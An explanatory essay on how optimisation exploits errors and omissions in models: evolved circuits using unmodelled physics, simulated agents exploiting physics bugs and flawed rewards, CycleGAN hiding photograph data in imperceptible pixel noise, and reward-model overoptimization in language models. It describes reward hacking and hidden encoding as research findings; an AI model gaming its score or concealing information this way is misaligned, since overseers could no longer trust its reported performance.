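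The radio involves two separate faults. The scoring was flawed because it rewarded signal strength and 2 milliseconds of steadiness, so a circuit could score well without generating any oscillation of its own. The circuit also used the tracks and the open switch to receive a signal, which is omitted-mechanism use because the circuit diagram has no aerial. The faults need different repairs. A much longer sampling time might have exposed the unsteady signals, but it wouldn't have stopped a circuit from picking up a steadier one. Shielding the board would have removed the signals from the room, but the score would still have rewarded noise.

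The ten successful circuits are in some ways the purer example, because they did what Layzell wanted. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed their frequency by as much as 30%. Layzell also built a simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuit, but it didn't oscillate. Bird and Layzell suspect that the switches play an important part, but they could probe only the switches' connections, not the circuitry inside.

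Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading a stopped circuit made it work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the equipment set the switches in their original order. The circuit apparently needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that this order created. Fixing the power supply would therefore have removed the dependence on the iron but not the dependence on the switch order.

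A simulation could have produced the radio only if its programmer had thought to include radio waves. Bird and Layzell point out that simulating any sensor requires the programmer to list in advance the signals that can reach it. Testing on real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but it also lets the search use signals in the laboratory that nobody thought to list.

### Other circuits, and other materials

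In an earlier experiment, Layzell found the hidden component. He set the search to build a NOT gate (an inverter) with two transistors. After about 2,500 generations it had a nearly perfect gate that didn't use the board's connection to 0 volts. According to the circuit diagram, the gate shouldn't have worked. It was connected to 0 volts through the oscilloscope Layzell was using to watch the output, and it stopped working when he unplugged the instrument. Bird and Layzell add that a simulation of the gate worked once it represented the oscilloscope as a resistance. The gate also scored almost the same with other sets of transistors, so a test that only swapped transistors would not have revealed its dependence on the oscilloscope.

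Layzell evolved another, less exotic NOT gate from a poor design of his own, and its score tripled within 470 generations. The gate still had a single transistor, connected in essentially the same way. Most of the improvement came from the switches, each of which has a resistance of about 50 ohms. The search had used every spare path to connect the transistor to 0 volts several times in parallel, which lowered the combined resistance. The board's designers knew about the switches' resistance, but anyone who thought of a closed switch as a plain wire would have seen no point in the extra connections.

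Other researchers found similar effects on different chips. *Evolution in Materio* (Harding, Miller and Rietman) reviews an oscillator that Huelsbergen and colleagues evolved on an FPGA with a string of about 10,000 bits. A digital chip should produce a square wave, but this one produced a sawtooth between about 1.5 and 3.8 volts, with random spikes above 5 volts. The oscillator still worked on another chip of the same type, at a slightly different frequency.

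Harding and colleagues also moved the search from silicon to liquid crystal, the material in flat displays. They replaced an ordinary display's driver, which switches its outputs fully on or fully off, with a set of switches so that the search could vary the voltages, where they were applied, and where the result was read. The search found settings that made the display distinguish between tones. Harding and Miller also report evolving logic gates in liquid crystal and a real-time robot controller (Harding and Miller, 2005).

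A much older device used even cruder material. Bird and Layzell recount that in 1958 the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated a dish of iron salt solution with platinum electrodes. Current made iron threads grow between the electrodes, and threads that carried no current dissolved. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, and in about half a day he trained a dish to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

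The liquid crystal and iron thread experiments show that a search can use physical effects that no one has described. But no engineer had specified how a display should behave as a tone detector or a logic gate, so there was hardly an abstraction to leave. A logic chip does come with a specification, which makes the FPGA results more relevant to engineers who rely on one.

### Repetitions on modern chips

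For years nobody could easily repeat Thompson's experiment, because Xilinx had discontinued the chip he used and manufacturers had stopped publishing how the configuration bits of newer chips control the hardware. Engineers then reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used that format to revive the method in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*.

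They began with a control, an oscillator they had designed by hand. On four chips of the same model, it ran at frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Any circuit that gets its timing from gate delays will vary in this way, whoever designed it, so a change of frequency from chip to chip doesn't by itself show that a search has produced an unusual circuit.

They then evolved an oscillator to match a target number of pulses per second. Over 100 generations the search reached the maximum score. When the researchers moved the evolved circuit to three other chips, it did far worse than the hand-built design. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at about 30 kHz on the third, a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and the output recovered as the chip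 cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit produced its evolved output only once the chip had warmed for several minutes. This is stronger evidence of dependence on one chip than anything in Thompson's paper, though it comes from a single evolved circuit.

The score also had a weakness, because it counted pulses over one second and ignored their spacing, so an irregular signal with the right number of pulses counted as perfect. The winning circuit's pulses were irregular, and its frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues list the short test, the steepness of the scoring formula and the smaller transistors of modern chips as possible reasons.

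*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated the tone experiment on an iCE40 and again produced a working discriminator. Its equipment could load more than 130 times as many candidate circuits per second as earlier attempts on modern chips. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) applied the same idea to a newer Xilinx chip. Its networks of unclocked gates respond in nanoseconds, and their response varies slightly even when the digital input is identical. The researchers wanted to use this analogue behaviour for computing and doubted that a simulation would capture it adequately.

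### How many cases there are

At least a dozen published devices fit this pattern, counting the liquid crystal and Pask's dish, which is too many to attribute to one accident or one faulty chip. But they are less independent than that count suggests, since Thompson, Layzell and Bird all worked at Sussex and account for the most famous ones. The experimenters also set out to find unusual physics. Thompson removed the clock, Layzell removed the capacitors, and the 2024 researchers chose their gates for their analogue behaviour. A search that can't use the normal solution has to use something else. These experiments show that within a few thousand generations, often fewer, a search can find mechanisms that the simplified model omits, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do so with a clock and the usual parts.

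Collections of such stories, including the one by Dharna and colleagues, are an even worse guide to how often such cases occur, because astonishing runs are more likely to be included. For an earlier collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" selection.

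Some selection also works against reporting these cases. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat a surprise as a nuisance, fix the bug and carry on, so many cases never reach print. The reported cases therefore can't be used to estimate a rate, and it is unclear whether such an estimate would be too high or too low. Layzell's oscillator experiment is unusual because the total number of runs is known. Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator without a capacitor, and Bird and Layzell had trouble explaining how those ten keep time.

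## Designs and behaviours optimised in hand-written simulators

Thompson's search took weeks because it tested every candidate on a real chip. A simulator can often run as many trials overnight, and a bad candidate can't damage any hardware, so simulators are the obvious place for automatic design. But every simulator computes some things wrongly, and a search can exploit those errors. Many of them arise because the program calculates a system only at certain moments, places or speeds, on the assumption that nothing important happens in between.

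### Energy from the time step

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that controlled their joints. Lehman and colleagues recount that when he tried to evolve swimming, some creatures swam unrealistically fast by quickly twitching small body parts. His simulator used Euler's method, the simple updating rule that makes a simulated spring gain energy at every step. It worked well for typical motion, but its errors built up when parts moved fast.

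A single step shows where the extra energy comes from. Suppose the weight is 1 kilogram, the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, and the steps again last 0.01 seconds. Someone pulls the weight out by 10 centimetres and lets go, so the spring holds 0.5 joules. In the first step, Euler's method calculates the new position from the old speed, which was zero, so the weight stays where it is. It calculates the new speed from the old stretch, which gives 0.1 metres per second. The spring still holds 0.5 joules, but the weight now also has 0.005 joules of kinetic energy, so the total has risen by 1%.

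The same thing happens at every later step. With x for the position, v for the speed and ω for the spring's natural frequency (the square root of stiffness divided by mass, here 10 per second), the rule is

x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v − ω²xΔt

and the energy per kilogram is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). If one puts x′ and v′ into that formula, the two terms containing x times v cancel, which leaves

E′ = E × (1 + (ωΔt)²)

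The factor is always greater than 1, so the errors never average out. It contains the square of ω, so fast parts gain far more energy than slow ones. Over one simulated second, the energy of a spring with ω = 1 grows by 1%, while that of a spring with ω = 30 grows about 5,500 times. A light part on a stiff joint has a high ω, which is consistent with the small twitching parts of Sims's swimmers.

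Drag can hide the fault from a programmer who tests the simulator only on slow swimmers. Suppose the simulated water takes away 3% of a part's energy at each step. A part with ω = 10 gains 1% from the fault and loses 3% to drag, so it slows down as it should. At ω = 20 it gains 4% and loses 3%, so it keeps speeding up.

Changing one line of code fixes the spring simulation. If the program updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to move the weight, the energy oscillates within about 5% of its starting value instead of growing. Sims also had to fix a separate bug in his collision code, which threw creatures into the air when they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. After he fixed these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

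Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots built from cells, in a simulator that set its time step on the assumption that bodies with more cells are less stable and need shorter steps. Over the generations the robots shrank to a few cells, so the simulator took long steps. During a long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them out, and the robots used these pushes to vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

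The energy gain follows nearly the same formula as the spring's. Many simulators model the ground as a stiff spring. A foot that arrives at speed v can sink by as much as vΔt before the ground starts to push back. The push then returns energy that the foot did not lose while sinking, up to (ωΔt)² times the energy it arrived with, where ω now depends on the ground's stiffness and the foot's mass. If ω is 100 per second, a time step of 1 millisecond adds at most 1% to the foot's energy, while a step of 10 milliseconds can double it.

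Sims's creatures could raise only ω, but Cheney's robots could also raise the time step Δt, because the simulator's accuracy depended on something the search controlled. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size, and adjusted how the time step was calculated. Only the last change addresses the cause. Both the swimmers and the drifting robots are clear cases of error exploitation, since a real body would get no such energy from water or a floor.

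### Stiffness from the grid

Structural engineers ran into a similar fault in the way their models divide space. In topology optimisation, a program divides a block into small elements and decides which should contain material, so that a part of a given weight bends as little as possible under its load. The usual method is a form of gradient descent, without randomness or evolution. It often produced regions of alternating solid and empty squares. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) reviewed this problem.

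The solid squares in a checkerboard touch only at their corners. In real steel such a contact has no width, so it would stretch or tear under almost any load. But the program calculates only how the corners of each square move, and interpolates the movement inside. Two squares that share a corner therefore stay perfectly joined there, and neither can show the severe local stretching that would occur around the joint. In 1995 researchers worked out the stiffness of a checkerboard under these restrictions and found it artificially high. Because the optimiser maximised stiffness per kilogram, this error made it favour checkerboards. This is also error exploitation, and probably the most serious kind to miss, because somebody might manufacture the part.

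An engineer can expose the error by keeping the design fixed, splitting every square into four, and recalculating the stiffness. The calculated stiffness falls with each split. Rerunning the optimisation on the finer grid is much less useful, because the search may return a finer checkerboard. Sigmund and Petersson address a related problem, in which the optimiser returns qualitatively different designs for different grids.

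Elements with more calculation points fix the simulator itself by modelling the corners better. Other remedies leave the faulty stiffness in place but stop the search from exploiting it. One uses a filter from image processing to blur each square's value with its neighbours', so that solid and empty squares can't alternate. Another limits the total length of the boundary between material and empty space, which rules out large numbers of tiny holes.

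### Wings designed for one speed

An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) reports that early attempts to optimise airfoils for speeds near that of sound gave encouraging results but also some unexpected difficulties. Those attempts used few design variables, mainly because each extra variable required more runs of the flow program. Better methods of calculating gradients later made it practical to use many variables, which also gave the search more freedom to tailor a shape to the exact test conditions.

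When a wing moves at close to the speed of sound, the air over its top can become supersonic and then slow abruptly in a shock wave, which adds drag. An optimiser that evaluates candidate airfoils only at Mach 0.75 (three quarters of the speed of sound) can shape the surface so that the shock is weak at that speed. At other speeds, the same shape may produce several shocks and perform worse than the airfoil it replaced. Engineers call this point optimisation and find it by calculating the drag at speeds not used in the optimisation.

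The natural remedy is to score each shape at several speeds. Drela compared designs for one, two and four operating points, and the problem tends to return between the chosen points. A later proof shows that ruling out point optimisation at the sampled speeds requires more speeds than free design variables. With 20 variables and four speeds, the search can still tune the shape to each speed separately. It would need at least 21 speeds, with a separate flow calculation at each speed for every candidate shape.

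Strictly speaking, point optimisation is neither error exploitation nor omitted-mechanism use. If the flow program is accurate, the wing really will have low drag at Mach 0.75, and the fault is in the score, which measures drag at one speed instead of over a whole flight. But the flow program can also be wrong. XFOIL, a popular and fast one, uses a simple correction for the compression of air that is good enough for design up to about Mach 0.65. Above that, shocks affect the flow too much for the correction to be reliable. A search that used XFOIL at Mach 0.75 would be exploiting an error if it favoured a shape because the program missed its shocks.

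### Values outside the expected range

Other searches have pushed a quantity so far that the program's formulas or arithmetic broke down. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the team asked why the physics model had allowed it. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next search found arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

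Both results are examples of error exploitation. The physicists had presumably checked their model on arrangements that a physicist would consider, which would not include atoms on top of each other. Their reaction is understandable, but another round of patching might have been worthwhile, since each failure revealed a missing validity condition that they could write down.

In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving control software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator and found that some solutions produced forces too large for the computer to store. Such a number can roll over to zero,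 like a car's mileage counter. The most violent landings got perfect scores because a recorded force of zero meant no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

Very small numbers can also cause errors, and in one experiment a neural network exploited them. Neural networks normally alternate linear layers with nonlinear functions. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers and adds up the results, while a nonlinear function might, for example, set negative values to zero. Without the nonlinear functions, extra layers should add nothing, just as multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), a post by Jakob Foerster, describes a network made only of linear layers that computes nonlinear functions anyway.

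Rounding makes the computer's addition nonlinear near zero. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest ordinary positive number is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸, and the software Foerster used rounded anything closer to zero down to zero in most of its operations. In units of that smallest number, 2.5 − 1.6 + 1 should equal 1.9. Combining the first two terms first gives 0.9, which is rounded to 0, so the total is 1. Combining the last two first gives −0.6, which is also rounded to 0, so the total is 2.5. A network whose signals are all this small therefore has a nonlinear function built into its layers.

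Foerster scaled the network's signals down by a factor of 2¹²⁵ to bring them into this range. Backpropagation, the usual training method, computes gradients from the layers' formulas, which are linear, so the gradients don't reflect the rounding. He therefore used evolution strategies, which change the network's numbers at random, run the actual program, and move towards the changes that scored better. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the linear network trained by backpropagation correctly classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images. With evolution strategies and tiny signals, the same network correctly classified more than 99% of the training images and 96.7% of the test images.

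The comparison changes both the training method and the size of the signals. OpenAI doesn't report a run of evolution strategies with signals of normal size, which would have separated the two effects. Still, rounding is almost certainly the explanation, because no training method gets a truly linear classifier close to 99% on those training images.

Feldt's landings are error exploitation, since they would have torn a real aircraft apart. The linear network is omitted-mechanism use, since it does recognise digits on the computer that trained it, and does so better than the mathematical description of its layers allows. It would probably do much worse on a computer set to keep numbers below 2⁻¹²⁶ instead of rounding them to zero, and few people would think to mention that setting when handing over a trained network. Foerster was looking for this effect and chose the scale to produce it, so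 the experiment shows that a search can compute with rounding errors but gives little evidence of how often one would do so by accident.

### Rules missing from a game

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hiders earned a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one while any was visible, and seekers got the reverse. All the agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area.

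The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box, and riding it to the hiders' fort. The program moved an agent by applying a force to its body, whether or not the agent was touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it moved the box too. A person who tried this would push the box backwards with their feet as hard as they pulled it forwards with their hands, and would get nowhere.

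Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator. Baker and colleagues list it among small inaccuracies in the design of their environment. That description seems more accurate, because MuJoCo correctly computed the effects of a force that shouldn't have existed. An engineer could fix box surfing by applying the force only while an agent is on the ground. The exploits involving ramps relied on a fault in the physics itself. Hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at a certain angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Packt Hub, a trade publication, reports that seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle.

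An early version of the hide-and-seek environment had no boundary. Hiders picked up an object to hide behind and kept running, and the seekers never caught them. The physics worked correctly, but the researchers had forgotten to limit the playing area. They added walls and a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

The researchers describe no patch for box surfing. The hiders learned to defend against it by locking all the boxes before they built their fort, which means that they had also adapted to the simulator's error. A real robot with their training would spend its preparation time guarding against an attack that can't happen. Routine statistics would hardly have revealed the problem, since surfing only slightly increased how far boxes moved during the game. The surfing and the vanishing ramps are error exploitation if the playground stands for a physical one,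 but if it is just a computer game, they are winning moves that its designers hadn't thought of.

StarCraft II is a computer game, so a move that wins in it is a real win. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a set of small battles in the game, in which each trained agent controls one unit of an army. Foerster, who also worked on this project, told Dharna and colleagues that scores rose as expected in the first experiments with a simple reward. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in program, a fairly competent player, took over the units.

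This is omitted-mechanism use, because the battles were won by a built-in player that was missing from the researchers' description of who was playing. Unlike Feldt's, the score did not reveal the problem, because it rose about as fast as it would have through genuine learning. The team changed how the software handled the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer step in.

An agent can also miss out on a larger reward by taking an easy one. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools, first from videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the window at the right moment, the item appears in their inventory, although they haven't made it and can't use it. The agent was rewarded for these items too. It collected the reward for a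 crafting table without making a real one, so it never got as far as making a wooden pickaxe.

A second version of the agent, trained further on videos of the first few minutes of play, didn't fall into this trap, even though the bug was still there. The researchers guess that it already knew how to make real tools, which led to larger rewards later on.

In the most recent of these cases, from 2024, a simulated humanoid robot was given a standard walking task that restarts whenever its torso drops below a set height. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed that rule and searched for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that the robot couldn't move forward without either foot ever touching the ground. But it fell over at once and slid forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching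 anything. Nothing in the account shows that the physics was wrong, and a real robot might manage the same slide on a smooth floor. The restart rule had saved computing time, but it had also limited every search to movements that people would call walking.

### A photograph hidden in a map

What people can see in a picture is also a simplified description of it. CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style to another, stored information outside that description. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained two networks together, one to turn aerial photographs into street maps and the other to turn maps back into photographs. Two further networks judged whether the results looked like real maps and real photographs. The score also rewarded a round trip that ended close to the original image, which was supposed to make the map record what was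 in the photograph.

The photographs reconstructed from the generated maps were suspiciously accurate. One original photograph contained a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed that area as solid grey, but the dots reappeared perfectly in the reconstruction. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found faint variations in areas that had looked blank, while a real map given the same treatment had no such signal.

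Chu and colleagues then added noise to the maps. Random changes of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too small to notice, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any larger amount. Smoother noise, which changed neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. So most of the information about the photograph lay in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels rather than in the visible map.

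The researchers also drew a tree in two different places on a grass field in a photograph and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the second network produced a photograph with both trees. The two networks had in effect developed a shared code. The second network also became more sensitive during training, so smaller and smaller changes to a map could make it produce a chosen photograph.

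The task pushed the networks towards this. A street map leaves out details such as the colour of roofs and the position of trees, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. The exact photograph therefore can't be recovered from a map with no hidden signal, but the networks were scored on recovering it. This is omitted-mechanism use, because the hidden signal is actually in the file and carries the information. It is also partly a badly chosen objective. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel, an additional layer of numbers alongside its colours, to hold the missing detail openly.

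The same trick causes practical problems in biology. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise et al., 2023) used CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into realistic microscope images, so that another network could be trained to find nuclei without thousands of them being labelled by hand. In one severe example, the generated image showed a single nucleus, yet the network that converts images back into drawings reconstructed nearly the whole original drawing. The judging network did not reject the image because a microscope image with few nuclei still looks real. A network trained on such pairs would learn to find nuclei in empty places.

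Earlier researchers tried to clean the images with a noise-removing network or to mask the signal with added noise. Utz and colleagues instead removed the finest half of the detail from each image before translating it back, using the same transform as JPEG. The judging network still received the unfiltered image. A nucleus-finding network trained on the results scored 5.4 percentage points higher than one trained on ordinary CycleGAN output on F1, a measure that counts both missed and false detections.

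Even so, the generated images didn't match the drawings they came from, because the first network didn't draw all the nuclei it was given. The filter had made the return network rely on what the image visibly contained, so the drawings it made from the images did match them, and the team used those drawings as the labels.

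## Estimating beforehand how likely exploitation is

The reader who asked about V = IR also wanted to know when systems will use edge cases and when they won't. Nobody can calculate a reliable probability for a particular project. But the circuits and simulators described so far differ in ways that an engineer can check before a search begins:

- how strongly the search selects for a high score
- how large the model's errors are, and how often a huge one occurs
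- whether the search can change the details that the model omits
- how narrow the test conditions are
- whether a series of small improvements leads to the exploit
- whether the exploit is easier to find than the intended solution

Search pressure and the size of the errors are the easiest to put into numbers.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. Its simplest example, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), has three options that are all truly worth 0. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses it expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten options, the average disappointment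 is 1.54.

The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the winner's true value is no higher than that option's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's. Since the best option's overestimate averages zero, the winner's averages at least zero.

Candidates in a real search differ in true merit as well. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and that merit and model error are independent and normally distributed (in the familiar bell curve), each with a standard deviation of 1. A score is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 normal draws lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, which gives the winner a score of about 4.6. The winner's score divides between merit and error in proportion to their variances:

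expected merit = score × Var(merit) / (Var(merit) + Var(error))

Here the variances are equal, so about 2.3 of the 4.6 is error. If the error's standard deviation is 0.1 instead, error makes up about 1% of the variance, and only 0.03 of a winning score of 3.26 is error. Making the model ten times as accurate therefore cuts the error in the winning score about seventyfold.

In both cases more search still produces better designs. With equal variances, the winner's true merit averages 1.1 among ten candidates, 2.3 among 1,000 and 3.4 among a million. A team can safely keep searching as long as it doesn't take the winning score at face value. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with the value expected beforehand, which here means halving the estimate.

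An error that is the same for every candidate doesn't affect the choice. If a simulator overrates every wing by 5%, the ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share such errors, and that this reduces the disappointment. Large true differences between the options also reduce it. In 2007, they corrected their figures for that case because of a mistake in their simulation model, but the pattern remained.

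### Errors that are usually small and occasionally enormous

The reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen. Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. For example, if the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, one candidate in 1,000 has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 100. If merit is still normally distributed, a merit above 10 occurs about once in 10²³ candidates. So a candidate that scores 100 almost certainly has ordinary merit and an error of about 100.

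| Candidates | Winner's true merit, normal error | Winner's true merit, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | about 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | about 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a longer search makes the result worse, until the winner is hardly better than a candidate picked at random. A trial run with ten candidates would not reveal this, because both kinds of error lead to about the same result at that size.

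*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the error is independent of merit. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than merit's, the average merit of candidates above a score threshold falls back to the population average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough, the average merit of those candidates grows without limit, provided merit has no upper limit. A penalty on moving away from the starting model doesn't rule out the bad outcome when the error is heavy-tailed.

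Whether the error is independent of merit matters as much as how heavy its tail is. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which scores are exact for candidates whose merit is more than 1 away from the average, while scores for middling candidates have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero and are not heavy-tailed. Yet nearly all the very high scores go to middling candidates, because large positive errors are far more common than outstanding merit.

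Simulator errors are probably often of the dangerous kind. Feldt's landing simulator and Sims's updating rule were both reasonable for typical candidates but very wrong for a few, so measuring the average error on typical designs would have revealed neither fault. Even a small maximum error isn't complete protection, since Foerster got a network to compute with rounding errors, though only by setting it up to do so.

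### Raising the pressure on a learned model

The best measurements of rising search pressure come from language models. Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise a chatbot to score well on it. This model of people's judgement has errors that the chatbot can exploit.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people, because human judgements at every stage would have cost too much. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and recorded the large reward model's score as the true reward.

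They searched in two ways. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability of answer x after optimisation and Q(x) is its probability before. For best-of-n this works out at log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R followed these curves:

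best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how quickly the gain wears off. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. But d grows very slowly with n, so if the peak came at 1,000 answers, the whole gain would be lost only at about 50 billion.

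These fits deserve some trust because the researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A bigger language model didn't exploit the reward model more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true reward at nearly the same distance, though two sizes are too few to be sure.

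The true reward eventually fell, which can't happen if merit and error are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model had trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two other reward models looked mostly light-tailed, so they suspect that the errors depend on merit. Both explanations are plausible and compatible with each other.

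Those experiments used GPT-3-era models, and later work has mostly supported their results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods when GPT-4's choices between answers were used to measure quality, so skipping the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

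Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the effect of training data, which the 2022 experiments had left without a clear formula. They prove a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. The reason is close to the optimiser's curse. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data can't support a better choice than the best of those. The best of N normal draws is roughly σ√(2 log N) above average.

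In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to much smaller ones, and the researchers measured the highest true reward that each could reach. The gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. According to the theory, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. A linear fit in √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, log M fit almost as well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

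This changes the practical advice more than the basic picture. The allowed distance should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so a team with ten times the data can search only slightly further. But the theory covers only the best achievable gain and doesn't explain why the true reward falls when a search goes too far. The "true" reward again came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work.

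### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the agent's ability. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for simulations of highway traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained neural networks whose sizes differed by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly.

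One of the sudden falls occurred on a highway with an on-ramp, where the agent controlled some of the cars. It earned reward for high average speed, though the researchers wanted short journeys. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast but left the people on the ramp stuck. Testing only small networks would not have revealed this problem.

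Pan and colleagues also tried more training, finer control of acceleration, and better information about infections, each in a single environment. All three changes lowered the true reward, though better information about infections lowered it only slightly.

Most of these are badly chosen objectives, so they are indirect evidence about errors in a model. In Riverraid, though, agents were rewarded for surviving without shooting, and some used a real simulator error that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. Riverraid is also the counterexample, because greater ability doesn't hurt when the easiest way to raise the score is also what people want. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and earned more real points under the same flawed reward.

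Evidence from recent systems is less clear. Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models, large models trained on internet-scale data, can "supercharge" old failures. They support this with case studies but don't plot true reward against ability. The cheating rates that testers have measured in language-model agents are a better guide to how likely exploitation is.

### What the search can reach

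An error is harmless if the search can't bring about the conditions that trigger it. A fixed time step, for example, would have prevented Cheney's robots from triggering their simulator's error by shrinking. But it is easy to misjudge what a search can affect. Layzell's evolved inverter depended on an oscilloscope, though nobody had given the search control of one. It is safer to assume that the search can affect everything connected to the system, including the measuring equipment.

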